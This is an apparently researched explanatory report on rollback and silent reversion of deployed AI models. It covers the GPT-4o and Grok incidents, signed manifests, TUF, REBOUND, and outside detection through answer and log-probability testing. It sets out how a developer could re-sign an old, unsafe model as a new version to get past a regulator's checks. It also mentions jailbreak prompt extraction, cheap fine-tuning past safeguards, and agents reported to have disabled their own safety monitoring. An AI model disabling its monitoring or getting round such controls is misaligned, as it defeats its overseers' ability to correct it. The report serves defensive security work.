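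This was an authorised rollback, an approved and recorded return to an earlier version, and it made the service safer. If the server had rejected any weights older than the newest it had loaded, as the PIN checker rejects an old count, the flawed model would have stayed in use.

The older version was not better in every way. OpenAI had combined several changes in the update, including some meant to make better use of user feedback and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial when tested separately, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened the training signal that kept flattery in check. Because all the changes were in one set of weights, the company could not remove only the harmful effect, so going back to the older version removed every change.

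At first it was unclear which part of the system was at fault. *A comparison of ChatGPT/GPT-4o's previous and current system prompts* (Willison, 2025) links to a comparison of the two prompts, which a well-known jailbreaker had extracted from ChatGPT. It also quotes an OpenAI employee, Aidan McLaughlin, who blamed "a system message that had unintended behavior effects". A few days later, OpenAI's fuller account attributed the problem mainly to training, so anyone who had saved only the old prompt could not have restored the old behaviour.

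OpenAI announced the rollback but had not announced the update in advance, because it expected the effect to be subtle. It later acknowledged that this was an error and promised to announce even subtle changes. For a few days, hundreds of millions of people could have been using a changed model without knowing it. If OpenAI had also reverted the model without an announcement, many of them might not have known about the rollback.

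The second event occurred on July 8, 2025, when Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, posted antisemitic messages and praised Hitler. According to xAI's explanation, quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on July 7 the company changed code that Grok depended on. The change introduced "a set of deprecated instructions", which xAI had meant to retire, and they stayed in use for 16 hours. The Ukrainian technology site ITC.ua (2025) likewise reports that xAI had accidentally added old instructions to the system prompts, and that the language model itself did not cause the problem.

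According to xAI, the system reverted only in part, since a current model received old instructions. The company tested the instructions one by one to find the harmful ones. These included a statement that Grok was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct" and an instruction to match the tone and context of the post it was answering, which led it to echo any hatred already in the thread.

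Old instructions may not fully explain Grok's antisemitic posts. Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, reports that the posts followed a change xAI made to Grok's public instructions over the preceding holiday weekend, which told it to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". The old and new instructions therefore encouraged similar behavior within days of each other. Only xAI, which was investigating its own mistake, could test them separately.

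The old instructions arrived in a new software update, so a monotonic counter that xAI raised with every release would have gone up as usual, and a signature on the release would have been valid. Both checks would have correctly shown that the release was the latest one, without showing that some of its content was old. This technical lesson holds even if the old instructions were only part of the cause.

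### Who could revert it

The storage or cloud host has roughly the same powers as the attacker in the enclave papers. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (Forough, Kogias and Haddadi, 2026), a survey of TEEs for AI agents, points out that a cloud provider with access to the hypervisor (the software that runs customers' virtual machines) can read a model's weights and a user's conversation whatever protections the application adds. Such a provider could also restart the service from any signed version it has stored.

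TEEs suit this threat well, and they no longer slow systems much. NVIDIA's H100 processors extend the protected area to the graphics chips that run large models, and Zhou and colleagues cite measurements showing a slowdown below 7 percent for most queries on chips of that generation. However, Forough and colleagues warn that a boundary around one component does not automatically cover the others. If the model runs in a TEE but the list of revoked keys sits in an ordinary database, the host can restore an old list without touching the TEE. They name freshness as one of nine security goals, but they define it for attestation evidence and for the claims and results that agents exchange, not for the files a service starts from.

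The host could also mislead an administrator who has a good reason to restore an earlier release. Suppose a new release crashes, and the administrator asks the storage system which earlier releases are approved. The host returns last year's list, whose seal is still valid, and the administrator picks a release that the developer has since banned. *It's a Feature, Not a Bug* calls this a second-order rollback attack.

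A large cloud company has little to gain from rolling back a model or its logs, but the host is sometimes another party. Zhou and colleagues describe private deployments, common in finance, healthcare and government, in which the weights run in an environment that the customer controls or audits. Such a customer might prefer an older version if the latest safety update made the model refuse requests that the customer considers legitimate. They also describe resellers of access to other companies' models. A reseller could keep serving an old version under the new one's name, and its customers would need some additional mechanism to verify which version they were getting.

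An outside intruder has to steal these powers. Breaking into the storage system lets the intruder do what the host can do. An intruder who steals an administrator's password may have an easier time, because companies build tools for quickly returning to an earlier release when a new one fails. If the intruder uses such a tool, the system will find the old files, check their signatures and install them.

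Rollback matters more once a developer starts checking signatures on model weights. An intruder who could install any weights would do better to make new ones than to restore old ones. Zhou and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers got past the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo by training it further on ten examples, for less than 20 cents. If the servers load only weights that the developer has signed, the intruder can't install newly made ones, and an old signed version becomes the most harmful option left. Old trusted applications likewise became useful to attackers on phones that rejected forged ones.

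An insider already has some of the access that an intruder must steal. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) counts three incidents in 2025 in which users of X received a version of Grok with a modified system prompt. Two were blamed on rogue employees, and the third, in July, on a bad update. The modified prompts were not necessarily old ones, but an employee who can replace a prompt can presumably also restore an earlier version.

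The developer may also decide as a company to revert a system, in which case no employee has to hide the change from a manager. An older model may be cheaper to run, or a safety update may have annoyed paying customers. Chauvin and colleagues raise the possibility that a provider might quietly switch to lighter models when traffic peaks, but they don't report a case of it. A silent update, meaning an undisclosed change that affects how a deployed system behaves, can restore an older version as easily as it can install a newer one.

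An AI agent with write access to any of this state could also alter or revert it. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that in October 2026 OpenAI disclosed two incidents in which agents had weakened its internal safety monitoring. Neither incident involved restoring old state.

### Where the enclave comparison breaks down

The defences in the enclave papers depend on assumptions about who owns what, and several of those assumptions change for an AI service.

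| | Enclave on a rented machine | Deployed AI service |
|---|---|---|
| What needs protection | One program's saved state | Weights, classifiers, prompts, rules, lists and records |
| Who controls storage | The host, whom the program's author does not trust | Usually the developer, or a cloud company it pays |
| Who holds the signing keys | The enclave, out of the host's reach | The developer |
| Who relies on the result | The program's author and its users | Users, business customers, auditors and regulators |
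| Can reversion be legitimate? | Most designs treat it as an attack | Yes, as with GPT-4o |
| Is there one current version? | Yes, each save replaces the last | Often not |

The last row causes trouble even if everybody is honest, because an AI service may have several correct versions at once, whereas a PIN checker has only one correct count. OpenAI tests candidate models on a small number of users before a launch. The April rollout and its reversal each took a day or more, during which different users presumably got different versions. Chauvin and colleagues note that providers commonly let business customers stay on a fixed version so that their applications do not change unexpectedly. A customer who chose last year's model and receives it has not suffered a rollback attack. For these services, checking whether a model is the latest one often gives the wrong answer. It makes more sense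 to check whether the user is supposed to get that version, which requires somebody to keep a current list of the versions each user should get.

The larger difference is in the relying party, the one who acts on the claim that the state is current. In the usual enclave case, the relying party is the program's author. The bank that wrote the PIN checker wants an accurate count and fears the company that owns the machine. The bank has no reason to sign a false count, so its signature is worth trusting. A regulator that has approved an AI model after a safety update relies instead on the developer's files, and the developer may want to undo the update.

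Suppose version 7 of a model predates the safety update and version 8 includes it. A regulator tests version 8 and approves it. The developer could then take these steps:

1. Copy the weights of version 7 into a new release and call it version 9.
2. Sign version 9 with its ordinary release key.
3. Raise the release counter from 8 to 9 and add the release to its hash-chained log.

The signature is valid, the counter has gone up, and the log has grown by one proper entry, so every check succeeds. Under the definitions in the enclave papers, this is not a rollback attack, because the state's author has written a new state. Somebody who had kept the hash of version 7 could recognise the copied weights, unless the developer had first changed one parameter by a tiny amount. That would change the hash but leave the model's behaviour almost exactly the same.

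No source here reports that a developer has done this. The steps follow from what signatures and counters establish, and they need no special skill. Chauvin and colleagues observe that regulators assess a model at the start and assume the provider will keep serving it.

Software security has the same limit. SLSA, a set of security standards for the software supply chain, includes the case of a producer who deliberately releases a harmful version. It states that its controls cannot directly mitigate this, and that users need some other basis for trusting the producer. One basis it suggests is open source code with many active users, who may notice a bad change. A closed AI model has no close equivalent, because outsiders cannot read the weights, and even someone who could would have trouble telling from them what the model will refuse.

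TEEs do not remove the problem, because the developer decides whether to use them. Zhou and colleagues examined 50 published defences for AI services and found that customers or application builders could deploy 20 of them on their own. The other 30 needed the provider's cooperation, including every defence based on cryptography or special hardware. A customer cannot switch on a TEE in someone else's data centre, or check its attestation unless the provider makes it available. Apple does this for Private Cloud Compute, which runs AI requests from Apple devices, and also publishes copies of the software so that outsiders can compare what runs with what Apple has released. This protection depends on the company choosing to offer it, and a company planning to secretly revert its system presumably would not.

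Researchers have studied this case relatively little. Of the studies that Zhou and colleagues classified, 44.2 percent dealt mainly with whether a model follows its provider's policy, for example when users try to trick it. Another 13.3 percent dealt mainly with whether customers get the model they paid for, whether the service stays available at a predictable cost, or whether anyone can audit it. The real imbalance is probably greater, because they deliberately sampled only part of the work on policy-following. They also compared seven groups of standards and regulations and found that none covered, from the customer's side, whether the service matches what the provider promised.

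An independent record could at least make the developer accountable. *It's a Feature, Not a Bug* starts from the auditing principle that the party being audited cannot also be the trusted source of the evidence. Its design therefore puts a separate monitor between the application and its stored state. A malicious authorised person can still order a rollback, but cannot hide or deny it afterwards. The same design would work for an AI developer only if the developer did not control the monitor.

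### How often the signer is the problem

Enclave defences are still useful inside an AI company, because many employees, contractors and automated systems may be able to write to storage or restart a server, while only a few people can approve and sign a release. To the signers, everyone else is in much the same position as an untrusted host. An engineer who restores old weights to meet a deadline, or an intruder using that engineer's account, cannot sign a version 9 and so has to use version 7 as it is. A counter that the engineer cannot reset would reveal the rollback.

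A secret reversion by the whole company would also be harder to arrange than the three steps make it seem. Employees would have to prepare and approve the release, and others would see the model's behaviour change in their tests. Any of them could tell a regulator or a journalist, whereas an employee who can restore a file alone doesn't need anyone else to cooperate.

SLSA takes a similar view of ordinary software. A draft of its threat list, *Source integrity threats*, treats agreement between two trusted people as a proxy for what the producer as a whole intends, and applies the same controls to administrators as to everyone else. If an AI developer required two people to sign every release, one rogue employee could no longer change the system prompt alone. Two employees acting together still could, and so could one whose colleague approves requests without reading them, a case the draft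 leaves out of scope.

This is a good argument for adopting rollback protection internally, though nobody seems to have counted how many threats inside AI companies involve people with signing authority. The Grok incidents offer some support, since the company blamed two of the three on employees acting on their own. But three cases at one company are weak evidence, and a company has an interest in blaming an individual.

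The July incident also shows that a person can get old content signed without holding a signing key. If a change passes through the normal release process, the company signs it. An employee could therefore bring back an old prompt by submitting it as a new one, if the reviewers did not recognise it. A draft of SLSA distinguished a malicious producer from an authorised individual who makes an unauthorised change, but included a note that the difference was "still a bit fuzzy". The example in the note was a developer's stolen password, which could belong in either category.

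## Can version rules stop an older model from being served?

Phone makers number their trusted applications so that a phone can refuse old ones. An AI developer could also number its releases, and its servers could refuse any release below a protected minimum. The rule has to cover weights, filters and prompts together, and apply even on machines whose operator might prefer to skip it. Most of the parts already exist, but the claim that they can be combined for an AI service is inferred from how each part works.

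Suppose version 41 of a chatbot helps people write fraudulent bank emails. Version 42, a safety update, fixes this with retrained weights and a new classifier. Version 43 has faster weights and a shorter system prompt. An intruder, or an engineer rushing to meet a deadline, then tries to put version 41 back into service.

### The manifest, the minimum and the key

For each release, the developer writes a manifest, a short file that lists a hash of every part. The codes in this table stand for hashes:

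| Part | Version 41 | Version 42 | Version 43 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | A1 | A2 | A3 |
| Safety classifier | B1 | B2 | B2 |
| System prompt | C1 | C1 | C2 |

The developer signs each manifest together with its version number. Nobody can then pair version 43's weights with version 41's classifier, because no signed manifest contains both A3 and B1. When a server starts, it does the following:

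1. It checks the developer's signature on the manifest.
2. It reads the minimum version from protected storage and stops if the manifest's number is lower.
3. It hashes each file while loading it and stops if a hash differs from the manifest.

If the minimum is 42, a server given version 41 stops at step 2, even though the signature is valid and every file is intact. The minimum needs the same protection as the PIN checker's count, so the developer keeps it in a monotonic counter or on a group of machines that one intruder cannot reset.

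These checks run on the server, so an administrator who controls the server could remove them. To guard against this, the developer can encrypt each version's weights with a different key and store the keys, along with the minimum version, in a separate key service. The server runs inside a TEE, and its attestation shows that it is running the code that makes the three checks. The key service gives such a server the key for version 42 or 43, but gives nobody the key for version 41. A server without the checking code gets no key, so it can't decrypt its copy of the weights.

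Forough and colleagues describe attestation as a way to decide whether to release a secret to a machine. In the magazine ACM Queue, Delignat-Lavaud, Fournet and colleagues apply it to an example AI service, where the model's owner checks a server's attestation before releasing the decryption key. The owner does this to prevent theft of the model. The minimum version is an addition to their scheme.

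Withholding a key works only on copies that are still encrypted. A server that received the key for version 41 last month keeps the decrypted weights in memory until it stops, so the developer has to restart those servers after raising the minimum. The training team may also have an unencrypted copy. The developer could destroy every copy of the key, which would keep the encrypted release out of service even if somebody later lowered the minimum. But then nobody could examine that release, for example to find out what else it would have helped with.

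### What a signature on a model proves

Developers already have tools for the first check. Sigstore is an open-source framework for signing software, and the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) has published a specification for signing models. According to *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (2026), a signer can use an ordinary key, a chain of certificates, or Sigstore's "keyless" method, which ties the signature to an identity instead of a long-term key. NVIDIA follows this specification to sign all the models it publishes in its NGC catalogue.

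*Sentry* (2025) explains how a Sigstore signature works. The signer hashes the model's files, puts the result in a statement, signs it, and packages it with the certificates or public key that a recipient needs to verify it. The recipient verifies the signature and hashes the files again. If the signature is valid and the hashes match, the files are the ones the signer signed.

Version 41 passes these checks as easily as version 43 does, even if the signed statement includes the version number.

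A signature also covers only the files that the signer included. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes an attack that gets past Sigstore when the signature covers the weights but not the accompanying templates and configuration files. Signing the whole bundle and checking the signature when the model runs prevents the attack, but public model collections rarely do this because people treat templates as freely editable. Similarly, a manifest listing only weights would let somebody restore version 41's system prompt and classifier without breaking any version rule.

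Quantisation, which stores each parameter with fewer bits to save memory, creates another gap. It changes the model file, so the original signature no longer applies. A developer that signs version 42 at full precision but serves a quantised copy has to hash and sign that copy too. Otherwise the servers have nothing to compare it with and can't distinguish it from a quantised version 41.

### When the new version never arrives

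The key service can enforce a minimum version only on servers that need to contact it. Some customers run a developer's model in their own buildings, perhaps without an outside connection, and their host passes on any updates. If the host never delivers version 42 or the new minimum, the server keeps running version 41. A counter would not detect this, because the server never returned to an earlier version.

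The Update Framework (TUF), a 2009 open specification for securing software updates, distinguishes rollback attacks from freeze attacks. In a rollback attack, the attacker tricks a client into installing a version older than one the client already knew was available. In a freeze attack, the attacker keeps sending the same outdated information, so the client never learns of anything newer.

TUF addresses this by making the information expire. An automatic process regularly signs a short statement of what is current, and clients reject expired statements. Suppose each statement is valid for 24 hours, and the server receives one at 11 a.m. on Monday. The developer releases version 42 at noon, and the host blocks it. The server keeps running version 41 until 11 a.m. on Tuesday, when its statement expires without a replacement.

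TUF leaves the next step to whoever builds the system. If the server is built to stop, the host can easily cause an outage, but if it continues with a warning, the host can keep version 41 in use. Stopping seems right for a model with a known dangerous flaw, though a hospital that depends on the model might reasonably disagree.

The process that signs these statements needs a key on a machine connected to the network, where an intruder may steal it. TUF therefore divides the signing among four roles, so that a thief with this key can do little harm:

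| Role | What it signs | Use in an AI release |
|---|---|---|
| Root | The list of keys for the other roles | Replaces a stolen key |
| Targets | Hashes of the files | Approves weights, classifiers and prompts |
| Snapshot | The current version of every file list | Prevents mixing lists from different dates |
| Timestamp | The hash of the latest snapshot, with an expiry date | Reveals that updates have stopped arriving |

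Somebody who steals the timestamp key could prolong a freeze by signing Monday's snapshot again on Tuesday. They could not approve new weights, because the targets role has its own keys. TUF forbids automated keys for any role that clients ultimately trust for the files they install.

Expiry also depends on a trustworthy clock. If the server's host supplies the time, as is common in TEEs, the host could set the clock back to make an expired statement appear valid. A server that can reach the key service avoids this problem by sending a random number and requiring the signed reply to include it, as Nimble's clients do.

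A minimum version also makes possible what TUF calls a fast-forward attack, in which an attacker raises a version number so far that every later genuine update looks like a rollback. If an intruder set the chatbot's minimum to 1,000,000, every server would refuse version 43. The developer could limit this risk by requiring several signatures to raise the minimum and by capping it at the newest signed release.

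Some engineers doubt that expiry is worth the trouble. Sigstore's *Why does it need to be so TUF?* calls the regular re-signing a heartbeat and describes it as "by far the most controversial part of TUF", designed for a narrow set of attacks. The objection is fair for a developer that runs its own servers, since a fault in the signing machine could stop every server. It is weaker for models on customers' premises, where the host can withhold an update by doing nothing.

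The checks are also easy to get wrong. According to Cybersecurity Help, TUF's own Go implementation did not check for rollback correctly. A remote attacker could make clients install older software, one of the attacks TUF is designed to prevent.

### What Apple checks before sending a request

Apple's Private Cloud Compute (PCC) already uses attestation to decide where a key may go. Here the user's device holds the key, which protects the request. *Private Cloud Compute*, a technical overview Apple published before the launch, describes how the device encrypts the request so that only the servers it selects can read it. The device selects a server only if the server's attested software matches a release in a public, append-only log.

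Apple committed to logging the measurements, or hashes, of all code that runs on PCC. It also promised to publish the software images within 90 days of logging them or when the relevant updates are available, whichever is sooner. Researchers can run these images on a Mac. Model files have the same integrity protection as the code, but Apple mentioned only code in its commitment to log measurements, so outsiders cannot assume that a change of weights would appear in the log.

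A server can match the log while running an older release. The log is append-only, so an entry for version 41 would remain after Apple released version 43, and a server running version 41 would still match. Apple's overview mentions neither a minimum version nor an expiry date for log entries, though Apple may well have such a rule without describing it there. Apple can also retire a release by withdrawing its approval, because each server runs only code that Apple has signed and approved for that server.

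This matters for privacy as well as for safety updates. *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute* (2026) points out that cryptography cannot force a server to delete a request, so deletion depends on the software. If an old release had a bug that kept users' requests, returning to it would bring the bug back. The log would at least provide evidence that the release existed, and users can check on their own devices which software handled their requests.

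In June 2026, Apple announced that PCC would also run on Google Cloud, using TEEs from Intel and NVIDIA and Google's own security chips. According to *The Provenance-Privacy Paradox* (2026), Apple still approves the software, but users must now trust more companies' hardware and firmware. The paper adds that attestation identifies exactly which program is running but doesn't verify its maker's claims about what it does.

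Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues' proposal resembles PCC but addresses old releases directly. In their design, the developer registers each release in a public log run by a separate service, which returns a signed receipt. They cite rollback by a malicious cloud provider as a reason to check that a release is still current, and they suggest two ways to do so. Registrations can expire unless the developer renews them, as in TUF, or the log service can issue receipts confirming that nothing newer has replaced the release.

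With the second method, a receipt for version 43 might show that the developer registered that version three months ago and that it was still the latest yesterday. If the cloud provider has to attach a new receipt every day, it can keep serving an old release for at most a day after the developer replaces it. Both checks are optional in the proposal, which is a design for what an AI provider could attest and doesn't describe a running service.

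### Rollback protection during training

Version rules apply to finished releases, but a model's state can also go backwards while it is still learning. MammothDP, the system from Kirschte and colleagues that trains a model on sensitive records, protects that state directly. It keeps a privacy budget, a limit on how much the results may reveal about any one person. For each new batch of data, the enclave takes these steps:

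1. It opens its sealed file, which contains the model so far, the remaining budget and the latest value of a hash chain over the training data.
2. It compares the chain value with a copy in protected storage.
3. It adds the new data to the chain and writes the new value to protected storage.
4. It trains the model and deducts the privacy cost from the budget.
5. It seals the new model, budget and chain value together.

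An attacker who restores yesterday's file to recover yesterday's budget fails at step 2. The attacker also cannot keep today's model and restore only the budget, because one seal covers all three items. After a crash during step 4, the enclave can repeat the step only with the same data and the same noise, as in Memoir. The seed for the noise comes from random numbers that the data owners supply at the start.

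MammothDP trains decision trees, which are far smaller than language models. Training one tree on a million records takes about eight seconds, so repeating a step after a crash takes little time. Exactly repeating a training step of a large language model would be much harder. Spoczynski and Melara (2025), in *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models*, note that random processes and hardware-specific optimisations make a training run difficult to reproduce. A developer could still adopt part of the design by sealing each model checkpoint together with a hash chain over the training data and settings that led to it.

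### Hashing a terabyte

The third check in the manifest design requires a server to read and hash every byte of the weights. The largest models can run to terabytes, so the time matters. For one terabyte, it depends on where the bottleneck is:

| Speed | What sets the limit | Time for one terabyte |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 gigabytes a second | Slow hashing on one processor core | 33 minutes |
| 2 gigabytes a second | Faster hashing on one core | 8 minutes |
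| 32 gigabytes a second | The connection to one graphics processor (GPU) | 31 seconds |
| 3 terabytes a second | The memory of a high-end GPU | 0.3 seconds |

The last two speeds come from Spoczynski and Melara, who argue that the GPUs running the model should also hash it. They estimate that ordinary processors need several minutes to hash 100 gigabytes and can take tens of minutes for a model close to a terabyte. Elsewhere they estimate 50 to 100 hours for 10,000 model variants of 50 gigabytes each, which works out to 6 to 12 minutes per terabyte. These estimates differ severalfold, so the case for GPUs depends partly on which is right.

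Much of the gain also comes from splitting up the work, which does not require a GPU. A Merkle tree lets the developer hash the weights in pieces and put only the top hash in the manifest. Sixteen ordinary cores at 2 gigabytes a second each could hash a terabyte in 31 seconds, if the storage could supply the data that fast. The advantage of hashing on GPUs is that the weights have to be sent there anyway. If each of eight GPUs hashes its own eighth of the model, the transfer takes about 4 seconds at the speed in the table.

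Hashing on the GPU also has a security benefit. If an ordinary processor checks the weights and then sends them to the GPU, an attacker with access to the connection could swap them after the check. Checking them on the GPU prevents this, provided the GPU is inside the protected area. In 2025, Spoczynski and Melara's software could speed up the hashing, but proving to an outsider that the check had happened still depended on an Intel feature that extends the TEE to the GPU.

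A server that loads a model once a week can spend even half an hour hashing it. The delay becomes a problem when a service starts extra servers to meet a sudden rise in demand, or has to hash dozens of variants a day. An engineer may then be tempted to reuse a stored result instead of checking again. But the files could have changed since the earlier check, which would make the stored result out of date.

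### When several versions are current

A rule that accepts only the newest version would cause outages in a normal release. Suppose the developer starts by moving 5 percent of its servers to version 43. If it also raised the minimum accepted version to 43, the remaining 95 percent could not restart. Raising the minimum after every server has version 43 avoids this, but it would still block a return to an earlier version, which the developer may need to make, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o.

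The minimum should therefore rise when the developer decides that an old version is unacceptable, not whenever a new one is released. Version 42 fixes the fraud problem, so the minimum becomes 42 once the servers have that version, and stays at 42 when version 43 arrives. Somebody has to be responsible for deciding when to raise the minimum. Most of the phone makers in Busch and colleagues' study had version numbers available and never raised them.

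A single minimum version fails when some customers stay on older versions. Suppose a bank built its application on version 40, which has the same flaw as version 41. The developer fixes the flaw for the bank and releases the result as 40b. A minimum of 42 would block 40b, while a minimum of 40 would allow the flawed version 41.

The developer can instead sign a list of acceptable releases, in this case 40b, 42 and 43, and have the key service follow it. The list can also record which customers should get which release. Only one list is current at a time, even when several models are, so a monotonic counter can protect the list in the usual way. The list is also small enough to replace every few minutes, while a new set of weights may take a day to reach every server.

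This moves the problem to the list, because a host that substitutes last month's list can bring version 41 back.

### Allowing a rollback without allowing every rollback

*It's a Feature, Not a Bug* presents REBOUND, a system that protects lists of releases from unauthorized rollback while letting administrators roll back on purpose. Earlier designs sealed only the current files, so an old list of releases kept a valid seal. REBOUND also seals the history and the decisions about it.

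It keeps three append-only Merkle trees. One records every version of every file, another records the named releases that an administrator can return to, and the third is an audit log. REBOUND combines their top hashes into one:

R = Hash(versions ‖ releases ‖ log)

The program then seals R with the value of a monotonic counter. Before using any record, it checks the record against the latest R. Last month's list matches an earlier R, so it fails the check.

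Suppose versions 41, 42 and 43 were sealed at counter values 1, 2 and 3. The developer bans version 41 by adding a marker called a tombstone, which raises the counter to 4. Version 43 then starts crashing, and an administrator asks to return to version 42:

1. REBOUND confirms that version 42 is in the history and has no tombstone.
2. It adds a new entry with version 42's old hashes and a pointer to the original.
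3. It logs the request, the result and the reason, and can also log who made the request.
4. It seals everything under counter value 5.

Rolling back to an older model still moves the counter forward. A request for version 41 fails at the first step, and an attacker cannot remove the tombstone without changing R. If the machine crashes partway through, REBOUND raises the counter by two when it recovers, so any half-finished state that an attacker had prepared for the next value has the wrong number.

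REBOUND's designers added it to the release process of three programs, including llama2.c, a small program that runs language models. Building and deploying llama2.c took less than a second longer with REBOUND. For the database SQLite, the time rose from about 220 to 230 seconds. A rollback took about 20 seconds, and REBOUND accounted for less than one of them.

Operations take longer as the number of files and releases grows. After 100 releases of 25 files each, an operation on one file took between half a second and a second, so updating all 25 would take up to 25 seconds. The designers attribute much of this time to the software library they used for the trees. These times would be acceptable for releasing a model, but not for the PIN checker, which saves a new count with every guess.

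The tests used releases far smaller than a frontier model. Each was about 100 megabytes, so keeping the last ten took about a gigabyte. Ten releases with a terabyte of weights each would need ten terabytes of storage, and all of it would have to be hashed. REBOUND handles only the hashes, so its own work should not grow with the size of the weights.

A rogue administrator could place a tombstone on version 42, which would prevent the developer from returning to it if version 43 failed. The log would record the action but not undo it. The designers suggest requiring two of three people to approve a tombstone, but leave such policies to future work.

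### Version 44

None of these rules stops the developer from signing version 41's weights again as version 44, and the key service would then release the key. In REBOUND's design, the tombstone on version 41 blocks a request to roll back to it but, as described, not an ordinary update containing the same files.

REBOUND would leave a trace of such a release. When an auditor reconstructs a file's history, the program looks up where each hash first appeared, so it would show that version 44's weights first appeared in version 41. The key service could also keep a list of banned hashes and refuse A1 under any version number.

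Changing a single parameter gives the weights a new hash and defeats both checks. Hashing each layer separately would reveal a copy with one changed parameter, because all the other layers would still match version 41, but someone hiding the copy could change one parameter in every layer with hardly more work. Comparing hashes therefore detects an old file that an engineer re-releases by mistake or in a hurry, but does little against a developer who means to deceive.

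A counter records the order of releases, not their safety, so the developer could bring back an older model's harmful behavior without reusing its weights. If it trained version 43 a little further on examples that reward compliance, the result might help with fraudulent emails again. That result would be released as version 44, a new model with a complete and accurate history. This can happen unintentionally, as OpenAI's sycophantic update showed.

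A developer could add that information by making the key's release depend on tests as well as on the version number. In Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues' design, outside experts can register reviews in the log, and a model's owner can set conditions for releasing its key. The key service could require an independent tester's signed statement naming the manifest's hash. Even a copy of version 41 with one changed parameter would then need a new test before any server could run it. This helps only if the tests would reveal the old behaviour and someone other than the developer controls the key service. A developer who controlled the service could drop the condition.

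## Can an outsider detect that a model has been reverted?

Customers and regulators cannot see a developer's key service, counters or manifests. Unless the developer offers more evidence, such as the attested serving in Apple's Private Cloud Compute, they have to detect a reversion from what the developer publishes about its versions and from the answers they get from the model.

### What providers disclose

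Abraham and Bucknall (2026), in *Silent Updates*, examined what nine AI developers, and seven companies that host other developers' models, disclose about changes after release. They scored the developers on up to 29 questions worth 37 points, covering matters such as version names, changelogs and safety evaluations. The mean score was 16.4, with a range from 8 for Meta to 23 for OpenAI. The results most relevant to reversion concern the API, the interface through which customers' programs send requests to a model:

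| What the developer provides | Developers, out of nine |
|---|---|
| Dated or numbered versions in the API | 9 |
| Numerical results from safety tests | 7 |
| Documentation on how to stay on a fixed version | 5 |
| A central list of which version each general name refers to | 2 |
| A way to link an answer to the evaluation of the model that produced it | 0 |

An alias is a general name that can refer to different models over time. DeepSeek kept the alias "deepseek-chat" through ten documented releases in 19 months. If a provider pointed an alias back to an older model, customers' programs would keep working and might give no sign of the change. *Specification and Detection of LLM Code Smells* (Mahmoudi, Chenail-Larcher and colleagues, 2025) reports that a detection tool found 72 of 200 open-source programs using language models called a model by an alias without specifying a fixed version.

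The zero in the last row means a regulator cannot confirm that customers are getting the model it read about. For example, OpenAI's safety report on GPT-5 gives results for "gpt-5-thinking", while the API offers "gpt-5-2025-08-07", and the report does not connect the two. Anthropic came closest, by naming the fixed version it had evaluated. But the version name returned with an answer is only the provider's statement, and a server running an old model could return the new model's name.

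The model host Replicate identifies each deployment by a hash of its contents and keeps old deployments available. Abraham and Bucknall take this as evidence that fixed identifiers are practical. A customer who sees only the model's answers still has to trust Replicate to run the files that match the hash.

One rater scored the nine developers, and a co-author checked whether the evidence supported each score. Nobody independently rescored them, so the totals are less reliable than the finding that no developer offered the link in the last row. The researchers searched specifically for counterexamples on every question where all nine scored zero.

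### Comparing answers over time

Asking a model the same question once before and once after a suspected change proves little, because the wording of its answers is partly random. A tester needs enough answers to tell a real change from chance.

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) compares two sets of answers to the same prompts, one from the service and one from a reference, which can be the published weights or the same service at an earlier date. The test lines up pairs of answers and counts the positions where they agree. If answers from different sets agree less than answers from the same set, the service is probably running a different model.

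With an average of ten answers per prompt, the test had a median 77.4 percent chance of detecting a real difference, such as compressed weights or hidden watermarks in the text. The chance was much lower when the only change was a switch from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers. In summer 2024 the test flagged 11 of 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models, and each audit cost less than a dollar.

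Gao and colleagues made one comparison that resembles a reversion, between the 8-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3 and its successor, Llama 3.1. Their test had 76 percent power to detect the difference. Two public releases presumably differ more than a model does before and after a small safety update, so such an update could be harder to detect with the same number of answers.

Log-probability tracking, developed by Chauvin and colleagues, gets more information from each answer. A model writes one token, a word or piece of a word, at a time. Before each one, it assigns a probability to every token it could write next, and some APIs return the logarithms of the highest of these. The tester then takes these steps:

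1. Send the single letter "x" several times, asking for one token, and record the log probabilities.
2. Average the values for each token.
3. Repeat this later and measure how far the averages have moved.
4. Shuffle the two groups of records many times to see how often chance alone produces a difference that large.

The method could detect changes as small as one step of fine-tuning on a single example. Hourly checks would cost about 14 cents a year at GPT-4.1's prices, compared with $146 for model equality testing. However, only 23 percent of the model services reachable through OpenRouter, a gateway to more than 60 providers, returned log probabilities.

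Chauvin and colleagues monitored 189 services for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in models with public weights. When they asked some providers about earlier suspected changes, two declined to give details and two did not reply, so nobody outside those companies knows whether any of the changes was a reversion.

A later method needs only the text of the answers. In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) look for prompts where two tokens are almost tied as the most likely start of the answer. With the randomness setting at its minimum, a model normally begins its answer to a given prompt with the same token every time, but on these prompts it sometimes begins with one of the two and sometimes with the other. Even a tiny change in the weights can break the tie, and then one of the two tokens stops appearing.

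They found such prompts for 78 percent of 131 services. In a separate trial, they monitored 53 services for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. A public changelog confirmed one of them, in which the host Together AI had redirected requests for a Mistral model to a model twice its size. Hourly checks would have cost an average of 52 cents a year per service.

### Recognising an old version

These studies test whether a model has changed, not whether an earlier version has returned, so what follows is inference from their methods. Detecting a reversion should be easier than detecting an unknown change if the observer kept a fingerprint of the old version, meaning its recorded answers or probabilities on chosen prompts. The observer can then check for a match with a model they have already measured, instead of looking for any possible change.

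Suppose an observer finds five prompts on which version 41 of a chatbot begins its answer with "The" half the time and "A" the other half. Version 42 always begins with "The" on all five. The observer records both results and later sends each prompt three times. If version 41 has returned, the chance that one prompt gives "The" all three times is one in eight. The observer would miss the reversion if all five prompts did this, and the chance of that is one in 32,768.

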